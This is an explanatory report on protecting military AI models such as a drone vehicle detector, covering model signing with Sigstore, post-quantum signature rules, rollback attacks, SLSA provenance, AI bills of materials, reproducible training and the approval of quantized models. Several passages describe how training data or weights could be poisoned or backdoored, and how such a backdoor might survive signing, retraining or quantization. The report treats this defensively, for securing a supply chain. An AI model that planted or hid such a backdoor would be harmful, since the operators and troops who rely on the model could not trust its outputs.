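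Sigstore's *Security model* describes how to sign without keeping a signing key. The signer's software creates a key pair in memory and never writes the private key to disk. The signer logs in through an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account for a short time. The software then signs the model and records the signature and certificate in a public log. Because the log records the time, anyone can confirm years later that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

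Edits to the log can be detected. The log combines the digests of its entries in pairs, repeatedly, until one digest remains, which the operator regularly signs. Changing an old entry would change that final digest, and anyone who had saved an earlier copy of the digest could prove it. The log also makes it difficult to sign models secretly, which, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, helps stop a rogue insider from releasing new models as if the company had signed them. This works only if someone reads the log, and Sigstore warns that misbehavior by its own services might otherwise go undetected.

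| | Long-lived key | Certificate | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the aircraft stores | The signer's public key | The authority's certificate | Keys for Sigstore's authority and log |
| What the signer needs | The private key | The private key and a certificate | A login, a certificate service and a log, all online |
| What a thief would want | The private key | The private key | The signer's login account |
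| Can an offline aircraft verify? | Yes | Yes, but it may miss a revocation | Yes, from the saved bundle |
| Can someone sign on a classified network? | Yes | Yes, with an internal authority | Only with a private copy of the services |

The public Sigstore service would be unsuitable for classified models even if classified networks could connect to it, because its log is public. Each log entry includes the artifact's digest and the signer's certificate, so an adversary could learn who signs a program's models and how often. Since release 1.1.0, the signing tool has worked with private Sigstore services. It reads the addresses of the organization's own certificate authority and log from a file.

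Outsiders monitor the public log, so a private log needs other monitors. The operational testers and the authorizing official's staff could each save the log's signed digest every week on computers that the log's operator cannot access. If the operator later removed an entry, the saved digests would no longer be consistent with the log. Each signer should also check the log for entries under their name that they did not make.

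A program that signs only a few models a month might do better with a long-lived key in a hardware device. Release 1.1.0 added support for these devices, which hold the private key and do the signing internally. A paper or write-once record of each signing, reviewed by someone who cannot sign, could then replace the log. The device prevents an intruder from copying the key, but while the device is unlocked, an intruder who controls the attached computer may still be able to make it sign a bad manifest.

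### Who signs models now

Sigstore released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025, and the OpenSSF published the format that June. Release 1.1.1 followed in October. The tool's package listing still describes it as alpha software, although Google called version 1.0 stable.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs each model just before publication, so the signature would not reveal tampering between training and signing. Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download its certificate from the same service that supplies the models. Someone who took over that service could provide a bad model with a matching signature and certificate. A digest stored beside its file has the same weakness. A defense program should obtain the certificate once, confirm it through another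 channel and keep its own copy.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes only a prototype from Google's work with Kaggle, although it calls Kaggle a hub with model signing built in. The hub signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account, and displays a "signed" status. Authors don't have to do anything extra, but the signature proves only which account uploaded the file, so someone who had stolen the account's password would get a signature too.

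IBM signs some of its Granite language models, and IBM's *Signature verification* names the IBM account that users should expect. Red Hat released its build of the tool as a technology preview, and PyPI (2026) lists version 1.0.1 with the date April 27, 2026. These companies all distribute models to the public. Their experience shows that the format works on very large files, but they can rely on internet services that an isolated military network lacks.

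### Signatures that a quantum computer could not forge

The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the cryptography rules for US national security systems, which legally include equipment built into weapons. Most signatures today rely on RSA or elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one. An attacker with that key could sign any model, and an aircraft that still trusted the key would accept the forgery. Nobody has built such a computer, and NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) acknowledges that experts disagree about when one will exist.

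The key on the aircraft needs attention before the signatures in the registry do. A program can re-sign an old manifest in seconds, but NSA notes that the software that checks firmware signatures is often hard to update and may keep the same algorithm for the life of the system.

NSA approves ML-DSA-87, the highest security level of ML-DSA, for every kind of signature. It also allows LMS and XMSS, which build signatures from hash functions, for software and firmware. It requires SHA-384 or SHA-512 for general hashing. Its guidance does not address model weights, so a program can avoid arguing about whether they count as software by choosing ML-DSA-87.

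Each LMS or XMSS key contains a limited supply of one-time keys, and using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures. NSA therefore requires national security systems that sign with these methods to use validated hardware, and it will not grant waivers. A computer that just verifies signatures, like the one on the aircraft, needs only tested software. The supply of one-time keys should be large enough for a registry that signs a few dozen models a year.

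New acquisitions for national security systems must comply with these requirements from January 1, 2027, unless NSA has noted an exception. By the end of 2030, programs must phase out equipment that cannot support the new algorithms, which become mandatory a year later. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that on December 2, 2026, NSA urged the owners and suppliers of these systems to move faster.

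Sigstore's model-signing tool does not appear to meet these requirements. The documentation for release 1.1.1 describes only elliptic-curve keys, including for hardware devices. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) explains that most of Sigstore also had SHA-256 and one elliptic curve written into its code. Trail of Bits has since made the choice of algorithm more flexible and written trial versions of LMS and ML-DSA, but these are not the validated products that NSA expects.

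Sigstore's developers are still deciding how to make it quantum-resistant. *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) compares three designs that protect the log, the certificates or both. In all three, the signature on the artifact itself still uses the older mathematics. The largest design would increase a bundle from about 6.5 to 43.6 kilobytes. That is a concern for a public log with a huge number of entries, but not for a model registry, because the bundle would still be tiny beside a 9.2-megabyte detector.

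The public Sigstore project may also choose algorithms that NSA does not accept. Hayden-IO (2026), a Sigstore developer, wrote in a proposed change that cryptographers generally consider the smaller ML-DSA-44 sufficient, and that no Sigstore client will support LMS. The developer expects the larger versions of ML-DSA to be used mainly for special cases such as government requirements. In an earlier plan, Sigstore (2025) described NSA's recommendation of LMS and XMSS as superseded, but NSA still approves both in its December 2024 guidance and urges some users to start with them.

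In late November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum method for attacking some problems in the family that ML-DSA depends on, which makes the choice less comfortable. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the method does not break lattice cryptography. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, reaches a similar view. Against the current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. But CIRG expects others to improve it, and advises organizations to continue the transition, use the highest security level they can, and design systems so that they can replace an algorithm quickly.

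LMS and XMSS do not depend on the mathematics that Anthropic studied, which is a reason to keep them available on aircraft that will fly for decades. CIRG also encourages combining methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. NSA did not require this in its 2024 guidance and warned that the added complexity can cause more failures than it prevents.

Instead of waiting for Sigstore, a program could keep the OpenSSF manifest, compute the digests with SHA-384 and sign the result with a product that NSA accepts, though it would have to pay for the integration. The aircraft's own settings should determine which algorithm it accepts. Trail of Bits recalls a flaw in some web-login software that let the incoming data choose the algorithm, so attackers could specify "none" and the software would accept their forgeries without a signature.

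### Why a signed model may still be unsafe

When NVIDIA's models pass the signature check, the tool prints "Verification succeeded." A maintainer could easily mistake that message for permission to fly with the model. Even after a successful check, the signer may not have known what was in the file, or someone else may have used the key. Officials may also have withdrawn the version since it was signed, and some computers may not enforce the check.

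An honest signer can still sign a bad model. If an intruder on the contractor's training computer alters version 7 before the signing step, the altered weights will carry the contractor's valid signature. Google's case for signing therefore holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. A statement about how a model was trained can also be false despite a valid signature. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises users to decide first whether they trust the signer, and to trust that signer less if a claim proves false. That may be enough for a company that can replace a bad model within hours, but it does little to help after a weapon has used one.

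Two-person signing gives better protection. The contractor would sign the model it delivered, a government tester would sign the model that passed the tests, and the loader would require both signatures. The tester should compute the digests on a separate computer, because a second signature adds little protection if both people sign at the same compromised workstation. Using two ordinary signatures avoids the need for a threshold signature, which several people produce jointly and which NSA has not generally approved. Neither arrangement would detect a backdoor that both the contractor's and the government's tests missed.

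A thief who steals a signing key can sign models without having to deceive anyone. Hardware devices make keys harder to steal, and Sigstore reduces the risk by using short-lived keys, but a thief who took over the signer's login account could still obtain a new certificate. The signer could discover this by watching the log for unexpected entries. Officials would then revoke the key or block the account, and send that decision to every computer that checks models.

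Revoking a stolen key also affects models signed before the theft. If a thief took the key in June, the signature that the contractor made in March is still genuine, but the thief can backdate a new one to March. A timestamp from a separate log or time service can distinguish the two signatures. Without one, the program should stop trusting any signature made with the key, compare each model it still uses with the digest in its test report, and re-sign the matching models with a new key.

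In a rollback attack, an attacker reinstalls an old model and does not need to steal anything. Suppose officials withdraw version 6 because it misses a new type of truck. Its signature remains valid, so if an attacker puts it back on the aircraft, it will pass every check described so far.

The Update Framework, a public specification for delivering software updates safely, uses signed lists of the current files to prevent attackers from passing off withdrawn files as current. Each list has a number and an expiry date. The receiving computer records the highest number it has accepted and rejects any list with a lower number. It also rejects expired lists, which stops an attacker from hiding a withdrawal by blocking all newer lists. Sigstore uses the framework to distribute its trusted keys, under the control of five keyholders from different companies and universities.

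An aircraft that had last accepted list 12, which named version 7, would respond as follows:

| What arrives | Model named | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List 11 | Version 6 | Refused, because the number is too low |
| List 12, after its expiry date | Version 7 | Refused, because a newer list may exist |
| List 13 | Version 8 | Accepted |
| List 13, after a fault in version 7 | Version 6 | Accepted, and the aircraft returns to version 6 |

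The numbers apply to the lists, not the models, so officials can still return to an older model by issuing a new list that names it. An attacker with a copy of version 6 cannot do this without the keys that sign the lists. The framework can require several keys for each list, which extends two-person signing to the choice of the current model.

These rules are harder to apply on a disconnected aircraft. The aircraft needs a clock that an attacker cannot set back, and it must store the last list number where nobody can reset it. Officials also have to choose the expiry period. If lists last 30 days, a unit that loses contact for six weeks could lose its vehicle detector during an operation. If they last a year, the unit could keep using a withdrawn model for most of that year. A program might let the aircraft keep its installed model after the list expires, with a warning to the operator,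 but refuse to install another until a current list arrives. Maintainers could carry new lists to the aircraft with other routine updates.

Even a sound signing system gives no protection if the loader doesn't check signatures. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* says that the signing tools leave enforcement to the user. It describes an early add-on for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. The add-on prevents a program from starting if its model fails verification, but it checks only programs that carry a particular label when they start. If someone forgets the label, the program can start with an unverified model.

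The checking tool can fail too. In version 1.0 of Sigstore's tool, the command for verifying a model could detect a bad signature and still report that verification had passed. It also returned a success code to other software, so an automated pipeline would have accepted the model. Sigstore fixed this in release 1.0.1. A defense program can look for such faults by giving its loader models it should refuse, such as one with a changed byte, one with an unlisted file and one signed by the wrong person. It should repeat the test on the aircraft's computer after each software update, because a correct result on a laptop does not show that the aircraft runs the same check.

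## Records of where a model came from

Provenance is the record of who made a model, how, and from what. It covers whether the contractor trained version 7 of the vehicle detector on the right video and by the right process, which a valid signature does not show.

Suppose an engineer picks the wrong folder and trains version 7 on last year's video. The digests match and the signature is genuine, because the contractor did make the file. Testers might notice that the model misses newer trucks, but they would be much less likely to notice a backdoor that an intruder planted by altering a few hundred frames. Google argued in 2023 that users need to know how a model's makers produced it, because inspecting the file is not enough. It proposed treating training as a build, the step in which software developers turn source code into a finished program. The training data then counts as a dependency,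 like a library that the program needs.

### A signed build statement

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is an industry specification for protecting builds and recording how they ran. The build platform, which is the service that runs the build, writes a statement about each one and signs it. For the vehicle detector, the platform would be the contractor's training cluster. In SLSA's format, a statement about version 7 might contain:

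| Field | What it records | Invented entry for version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| subject | The output and its digest | detector.pt, 5b0e71c2 |
| buildType | The kind of process | Train a detector from a settings file |
| externalParameters | Choices made by whoever started the build | Address of the training code, main branch |
| resolvedDependencies | Inputs, with their digests | Exact code revision, drone video, starting model |
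| builder.id | The platform | Contractor's cluster A |
| metadata | Start and finish times | March 3, 08:10, to March 4, 02:45 |

The platform's name refers to the hardware, the software and the people who run it, not to a single machine. Under SLSA, users should accept only specific pairs of signer and platform, because otherwise someone with a valid key for one cluster could sign a statement about a build on another.

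Software that receives the model then makes several comparisons, which SLSA's *Build* sets out:

1. It checks the signature against the platform keys that it already trusts.
2. It computes the model's digest and compares it with the one in the statement.
3. It looks up how well protected it considers that platform to be.
4. It compares the code's address, the kind of process and the external choices with the values it expects, and rejects any choice it does not recognize.

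A registry could take the expected values from the statement for the first version, accept that statement as given, and flag later differences. If version 7 came from the contractor's main code repository and version 8 came from an engineer's personal copy, the registry would hold version 8 until someone explained the change. The contractor could instead supply the expected values, but then no single employee should be able to alter them.

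Checking the dependencies is optional, and even at SLSA's highest build level the platform only has to make a reasonable effort to list them all. This gap is tolerable for most software but serious for a model, because the training data largely determines what the model does. Google acknowledged in 2023 that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models.

### When the statement is valid and the build is not

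SLSA has three build levels. Level 1 requires a statement, and Level 2 requires a hosted platform that signs it. Level 3 adds isolation, so that one build cannot interfere with another or reach the signing key.

An attack on ordinary software in May 2026 showed why isolation matters. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), attackers released 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a family of web-programming tools. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The attackers had planted code in a cache that TanStack's release process later read, and taken a login token from that process's memory. The malicious packages therefore had valid provenance that named the correct platform, code repository and release process.

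Several reports described this as Level 3 provenance, but the platform did not meet Level 3's isolation rules. According to SLSA, a platform that met them would have blocked the tampering with the cache. Training clusters also often share caches of data and libraries between jobs. If any job on the contractor's cluster can write to such a cache, the cluster could sign an accurate statement about a model that an intruder had altered during training. The release runs that published TanStack's malicious packages had ended in failure, so checking whether the runs succeeded would have helped its users. A model registry should likewise refuse a model from a training run that did not finish properly.

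Level 3 also assumes that the people who run the platform are honest. Google suggested using existing commercial build platforms for training that doesn't need specialized chips. Training a vehicle detector usually does need them, so the contractor would probably run its own platform and would then be vouching for itself in the signed statement. SLSA does not cover producers that deliberately make malicious software, and its guidance for buyers of a vendor's closed product is to focus on how trustworthy the vendor's claims are. A contract can require an outside audit of the platform. The government could also do the final training on its own cluster.

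### Building up from a signature

Few suppliers could produce all this at once. CoSAI, an industry group, describes three levels of maturity in its paper on signing, which also covers provenance. At the lowest level, a producer signs the finished model as a sealed package. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, which fits this level.

At the next level, the producer links each model to the ones it came from. The signed record for the detector's converted files would identify the original version 7, and the record for version 7 would identify the public model that the contractor started from. If researchers later found a backdoor in that public model, officials could find out which aircraft carried a model derived from it.

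At the highest level, the producer signs structured claims about the training process, the data and the test results, and the buyer's software checks those claims against a policy. A registry could automatically reject any model whose record lists an unapproved source of video.

CoSAI's general form for such a claim is "model X has property P, as attested by identity A," which still leaves the buyer to decide whether to trust A.

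Buyers and suppliers will often be at different levels. When a supplier provides only a basic signature, CoSAI advises buyers to keep whatever partial checks they can. A defense program would need to decide beforehand which records a model must have to be accepted. If its software accepts models without provenance records, an attacker can remove the record. OpenSSF's signature format currently covers the model files. In June 2025, OpenSSF announced that it was working with CoSAI to add details such as training data sources and hardware.

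### An AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of the data, software and models that went into an AI system. It overlaps with a build statement, but a build statement describes one run on one platform, while a bill of materials can also describe ingredients from earlier work by other organizations. Following the pattern in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, a short entry for version 7 could look like this, with invented values and a shortened digest:

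```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "vehicle-detector",
  "version": "7",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5b0e71c2"}],
  "pedigree": {"ancestors": [
    {"type": "machine-learning-model",
     "name": "public-detector", "version": "2.1"}]},
  "modelCard": {"modelParameters": {
    "approach": {"type": "supervised"},
    "task": "object-detection",
    "datasets": [{"ref": "drone-video-march"}]}}
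}
```

The "ancestors" field identifies the public model the contractor retrained. "Supervised" means the model learned from labeled examples, and the dataset reference points to a separate entry for the video. The digest ties the list to one exact file. Without it, the contractor could deliver a different model with the same paperwork.

CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main standard formats for such lists. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made CycloneDX 1.7 a formal standard in December 2025. The formats can record much the same things about a model, though they arrange them differently:

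| | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A "model card" with its design, uses, limits and test results | An AI profile with similar contents |
| Parent models | Listed as ancestors | Recorded as relationships between entries |
| Training data | References to dataset entries | A dataset profile covering sources, collection, processing and licenses |
| The training run | A link to a separate record of how the producer made the model | A build profile with settings, times and a digest of the configuration |
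| Other contents | Hardware, services, vulnerabilities and cryptography | Licenses in particular detail |

Neither format requires a supplier to say much about training. CycloneDX recommends a model card for each model but does not require one, according to the definition reproduced in erlef's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*. SPDX has an optional text field for information about training, as nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* shows, but it requires a statement about the model's license, according to SPDX's *AI*. A supplier could therefore meet a contract that asks only for "an SPDX file" by providing one that includes a license and almost nothing about the training data.

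Someone also has to fill in the fields correctly. SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024) acknowledged that many AI bills of materials were incomplete or inaccurate. Some registries now help with this work. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a product that collects some fields automatically, lets users edit others by hand, and exports the result in either format. A buyer would want to know which fields came from training logs and which someone entered by hand.

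### The Army's proposal and its reversal

In November 2023 the Army asked companies how to produce AI bills of materials for Project Linchpin, its shared model pipeline. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army Issues RFI for Project Linchpin AI Bill of Materials* (2023), the Army wanted software to extract the information automatically. The proposed document had three parts: a list of the software used to build and check the model, a description of the model and its training, and a record of where the data came from.

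In *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, Trail of Bits supported the idea of an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) but found it incomplete. A fixed list cannot show everything that happens during training, such as whether an attacker controlled the order of the training examples, which can be enough to corrupt the model. The company also wanted the list to cover specialized chips, data labeling and any later changes to the data. It warned that practical tools for tracing data automatically were still years away, so contractors would presumably have had to compile much of the list by hand.

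The Army dropped the requirement in 2024. Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official who had called the idea "critical" the previous August, told reporters that industry's feedback had changed the Army's thinking. Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs* reported that the Army would instead ask for a much less detailed "summary card", which Bang compared to a baseball card with statistics about the algorithm. Bang said the Army had only wanted to understand the security risks of companies' products and had never meant to reverse-engineer them.

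The Army remained worried about poisoned data and hidden trojans. Its alternative was to bring commercial models into an environment it controlled, then test and retrain them there. This gives the Army a good record of its own training but not of what the supplier did before delivery, and a backdoor may survive retraining.

Interest in the fuller document has since revived. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, quotes congressional negotiators on the 2026 defense authorization act, who said that policies on software bills of materials "should also apply, where feasible, to AI systems." Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, proposes a seven-part AI bill of materials that would accompany every model passed between the services. Besides the data and training history, it would include the results of security tests and the government's legal rights in each component. The paper presents this as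 a new standard for the department, which suggests that no common one existed in April 2026. This is one officer's proposal and does not show that the Army has changed its position.

### Trade secrets

Suppliers have a commercial interest in limiting what these records disclose. Two companies can use the same published model design, so one company's advantage may lie in how it selected, cleaned and labeled its data. A complete record would reveal much of that process. Suppliers may also fear that the government will give the record to a competitor hired to maintain or replace the model. A strict disclosure rule could drive away companies with large civilian markets, and the Army says that industry develops algorithms better than it does.

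The government needs to know a model's history to assess its risks. If someone finds that a public set of vehicle images contains poisoned examples, officials will need to know within hours which fielded models were trained on it, and a card of performance statistics would not include that information. They may also need the history for legal reasons. Courtney notes that some popular pretrained models have licenses that rule out commercial or government use.

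Secrecy is a much stronger objection to handing over the full training recipe than to naming the public models and datasets used. For private data, a supplier could provide digests, which reveal almost nothing about a large video collection but commit the supplier to one exact version. If an investigation began later, the supplier would have to produce files that matched. But digests would not help officials search for a poisoned public dataset if the supplier had resized or relabeled the images before computing them.

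The dispute also matters less for a model that the government pays a contractor to develop, because the program manager is already supposed to get testers access to the training data. It is hardest to resolve for a finished commercial product. In that case, a neutral laboratory might examine the full record and report only its conclusions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for treaties, in which a data center trusted by both sides reruns parts of the training.

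### Rerunning the training

Repeating a model's training usually produces slightly different weights, mainly because computers round numbers. A buyer therefore usually cannot confirm a supplier's account of the training by repeating it and checking that the weights match.

A computer that kept only three digits would round 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and the total of 100.8 would round to 101. A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. Training repeats such sums an enormous number of times, and each step starts from the rounded results of the last. Different chips may also generate different random numbers from the same starting value, and changing the number of chips can change the order of the training examples.

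Any difference changes the digest, so an ordinary rerun cannot show whether a mismatch came from rounding or tampering. Comparing the two models' accuracy would not reveal a backdoor either.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences for a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Their software, written at the company Gensyn, performs every sum in a fixed order, generates random numbers by position and feeds in the data in a fixed sequence. They published the data, the code, a digest for every training step and a saved copy of the model every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a chosen step on an ordinary computer, even one with a different make of chip, and should get the same bits.

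Training took about four weeks on 48 high-end chips, and the software ran about five times slower than well-tuned PyTorch. The model averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for a similar open model trained on ten times as much text. In a fairer comparison, on the same data, it finished with a training error about 0.2 higher than an ordinary PyTorch version, on a final value of 2.6. Reproducibility therefore mainly slowed training, and Donaghy and colleagues lost some accuracy by using less precise numbers than usual to save time.

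Repeating a few steps takes little compute but can miss tampering. If an attacker had corrupted one of the run's 80,957 steps and auditors repeated 1,000 at random, they would have about a 1% chance of finding it. With 250 corrupted steps, the chance of finding at least one would be about 96%. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will together cover the whole run, which is not an option for a classified model. But a vehicle detector can have fewer than 3 million weights, so a government laboratory might be able to repeat all its training.

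A program may not need special software for this. Ordinary libraries offer a deterministic mode that gives the same result each time on the same machine with the same software. The government could require the contractor to use this mode and then repeat the run on an identical machine, but it would have to keep that hardware and software working for as long as it wanted to check the model.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a check that requires less computation and lets a buyer find out whether the supplier used undeclared data without learning how the supplier trained the model. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the weights and data at each step and repeats randomly chosen steps while training continues. It increased training time by at most 19% for a model with 2 billion weights. The practical version relies on a disguised program on the supplier's own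 computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the supplier cannot imitate or modify it. That assumption is risky if the attacker might be a foreign intelligence service.

Even a perfect rerun only confirms that the declared data and code produced the model. If the declared video contains poisoned frames, the rerun will reproduce the backdoor. Auditors still have to examine the data, although they would at least know that they had all of it.

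### What a buyer can check

| Claim about version 7 | How the buyer could check it | What it must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| This record belongs to this file | Compare the digests | The source of the recorded digest |
| The contractor's cluster trained it | Verify the cluster's signature | That nobody had compromised the cluster |
| It started from a certain public model | Repeat the training from that model | Without a rerun, the contractor's word |
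| The contractor used this code and video | Repeat the training | Without a rerun, the contractor's word |
| The contractor used no other data | Repeat every step | After a partial rerun, the steps not repeated |
| It reached a certain test score | Run it again on the same test video | That the video represents real conditions |
| Qualified people labeled the video | Inspect a sample of the labels | Most of what the contractor says about the people |

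Test scores are the easiest of the supplier's performance claims to check, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that AI models on NVIDIA chips can also reproduce their outputs bit for bit without running slower, if the software avoids one class of operations and the operator records the hardware, software versions and how the system grouped its inputs.

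The checks on training depend on material that only the contractor has at first. The contract would have to require the contractor to deliver the code, settings, exact data and intermediate copies of the model, or at least deposit them with a third party. If the contractor deletes the training video after delivering version 7, the recorded digest will still identify the video, but nobody will be able to repeat the training.

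## What official approval of a model covers

Engineers convert the vehicle detector to run on the aircraft's onboard chip, so the digests, signatures and test scores for version 7 may all belong to a different file from the one the aircraft carries. Whether the approval of version 7 covers the converted file depends on what the officials approved, which could be a name, a version number, an exact set of bytes, a way of behaving, or the whole system that contains the model.

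### From 32 bits to 8

Developers commonly store each weight in 32 bits, which can represent billions of different values. Eight bits can represent only 256. A converter therefore chooses a step size for each layer and rounds every weight to a whole number of steps. One common method takes the largest weight in the layer, ignoring its sign, and divides it by 127. If that weight is 0.508, the step is 0.004, and some of the layer's weights would change like this:

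| Original weight | Divided by 0.004 | Stored number | Value the aircraft uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.508 | 127 | 127 | 0.508 |
| 0.1234 | 30.85 | 31 | 0.124 |
| −0.0571 | −14.275 | −14 | −0.056 |
| 0.0017 | 0.425 | 0 | 0 |

No weight changes by more than half a step, or 0.002. But the model adds up millions of products of weights and inputs, so the small errors can accumulate. Many converters also round the intermediate results that pass between layers. The converter chooses step sizes for those results by running the model on sample video, known as calibration data, so the converted file can depend on which video the engineers used.

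Most detections would hardly change, even though the model's digest has changed completely. A truck with a confidence score of 0.91 might now get 0.90. But the operator sees only detections above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.25, a truck at dusk whose score fell from 0.252 to 0.247 would disappear from the screen, and another truck might appear because its score rose just above 0.25.

### Five things an official could approve

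| What officials approve | Does it cover the 8-bit file? | What else it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| The name "vehicle-detector" | Yes, if engineers store it under that name | Every later model with the same name |
| Version 7 | Only if the registry lists it as version 7 | Any file that replaces the one at version 7's address |
| The exact bytes | No | Nothing |
| The behavior | Yes, if it scores well enough | Any model that passes the tests, even with a backdoor they miss |
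| The system containing the model | Yes, if the authorizing official sees no unacceptable risk | Other models added on the same judgment |

Approving a name means trusting everyone who can store a model under that name. A version number is more specific, but it depends on how engineers fill in the catalog. They could store the 8-bit file inside version 7, register it as version 8, or make it version 1 of a new model called "vehicle-detector-8bit". The file would be the same in each case, so nobody can tell from the number whether the tests apply to it.

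The exact bytes are the only one of these that the aircraft's computer can easily check. Approving exact bytes can be too strict, because saving the same weights in another format changes the digest without changing any detections. It can also be too loose, because the same file may give slightly different results on another chip or with another release of the software that runs it. The approval should therefore also name the chip and the software release.

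Troops care about how a model behaves, and approving behavior would suit a service that wants frequent updates. The contractor could deliver a new model every week, and an automatic test would accept or reject it. But a test only samples a model's behavior, and it becomes less reliable if the contractor can keep trying. A model slightly below the standard might have a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the contractor submits 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

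An approval works better if it combines a digest that identifies the file, test results that justify accepting it, and a system authorization that limits where it may run.

### Retest, sign the conversion, or test only the converted file

Testing the original in full and then repeating the tests on the converted file is the most thorough option and the most expensive. It lets engineers see whether a missed truck results from the training or from the rounding during conversion.

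Testers need to compare the original and converted models truck by truck, as well as by total. Suppose the secret test video contains 2,000 trucks, of which the original finds 1,900 and the converted model finds 1,890. The total has fallen by only half a percentage point, but the converted model may have missed 25 trucks that the original found and found 15 that the original missed, so the result changed for 40 trucks. If rounding were equally likely to gain or lose a truck, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the testers could not yet conclude that the conversion had done harm overall. They should still examine the 25 newly missed trucks, because if 20 of them are the same kind of truck at dusk, the converted model has a serious weakness that the totals don't show.

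Another option, which takes less work, is to test only the original and have the conversion machine sign a record of what it did. The record would contain digests of the original, the converted file and the calibration video, along with the converter's release and settings. Anyone could then trace the aircraft's file back to the model that passed. This suits a program with many types of aircraft, because a new chip requires only another conversion. Converting a model takes far less computing than training it, so a second, government-owned machine could repeat the conversion and compare digests, provided the converter gives the same output every time.

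A signed record proves where the file came from but not that rounding the weights was harmless. An adversary who controlled the training could in principle produce a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after rounding, and tests of the full-precision model would not reveal the problem.

The testers could also skip the original and test only the converted file that the aircraft will run. Their report would then contain the digest that the aircraft checks. But the results would apply to only one chip. If the aircraft later gets a new computer, the contractor will have to convert the original again, and the original will have no test results. The ordinary computers used for early simulations may also be unable to run a file built for the aircraft's chip.

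For a single type of aircraft, testing the converted file and keeping a signed record of the conversion is probably the best value. A program with a dozen different chips would do better to test the original fully and then run a smaller test on each converted file. That test should concentrate on faint and partly hidden vehicles, whose scores lie close to the threshold. In both cases, the approval record could look like this, with invented entries and shortened digests:

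| Entry | Converted vehicle detector |
|---|---|
| Approved file | Manifest with digest e41b90c7 |
| Converted from | Version 7, digest 5b0e71c2 |
| Conversion | Converter release, settings and digest of the calibration video |
| Tested on | The onboard chip, with one named software release |
| Evidence | Test report and security assessment |
| Permitted use | Finding vehicles from one type of drone |
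| Accepted by | Named officials, with the date |

### What the Department of Defense authorizes

The Department of Defense's AI cybersecurity Tailoring Guide, revised in July 2025, separates the model from the infrastructure layer, meaning the computers, storage and services that host it. The infrastructure layer needs an authorization to operate, but the model does not. The model instead goes through a procedure called Assess Only, and the resulting evidence goes into the system's authorization file.

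That evidence covers where the department acquired the model, how its makers trained it, and what the scans and security tests found. It also includes a software bill of materials and records of changes. The guide recommends storing models in a secure catalog and checking their integrity, but its lists of evidence do not include a digest of the model file. A program could therefore complete the paperwork without recording exactly which file was covered.

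Adding a model to an approved system "will typically not require a new system authorization." Cybersecurity staff must still confirm that the model introduces no unacceptable risk, and they should scan for vulnerabilities and insecure code whenever they add a model. The authorizing official decides whether the system needs a new authorization. It should get one if its risk has changed.

This arrangement is reasonable because few programs would find it practical to retrain if every retrained detector required a new authorization for the whole aircraft system. But it can leave a gap. The official might reasonably conclude that the 8-bit conversion adds no cyber risk, because the file contains no new code and does the same job. Losing trucks at dusk is a performance problem, and the department tells authorizing officials that they are not responsible for model performance, although test results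 should inform their decisions. Someone else, presumably the program manager with the testers, has to decide whether the old results still apply, and a valid authorization does not show that anyone has done so.

The guide does not define when a changed file becomes a new model. It describes a model as "consisting of an algorithm and data set." Read literally, this makes the 32-bit and 8-bit detectors the same model, because both come from the same algorithm and training video. The same model would also include every version the contractor retrained on that video, and perhaps one whose weights an intruder had altered. This is probably not the intended meaning, since the guide lists weights separately among the things to dispose of when a system retires.

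Approval also does not automatically transfer to a new use. If the Navy wanted to use the Army's detector on a ship, it could reuse the existing evidence, which the department calls reciprocity, but it would first have to check whether that evidence met the Navy's needs.

The guide is advisory. Its opening summary calls the contents "tailoring guidance and best practices," and the organizations involved choose which measures to apply. The guide does not apply to systems already in operation, although the department encourages their owners to use it when updating them. Separate department policy requires organizations to authorize every system and to select security controls from a standard list.

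### Which controls apply to models

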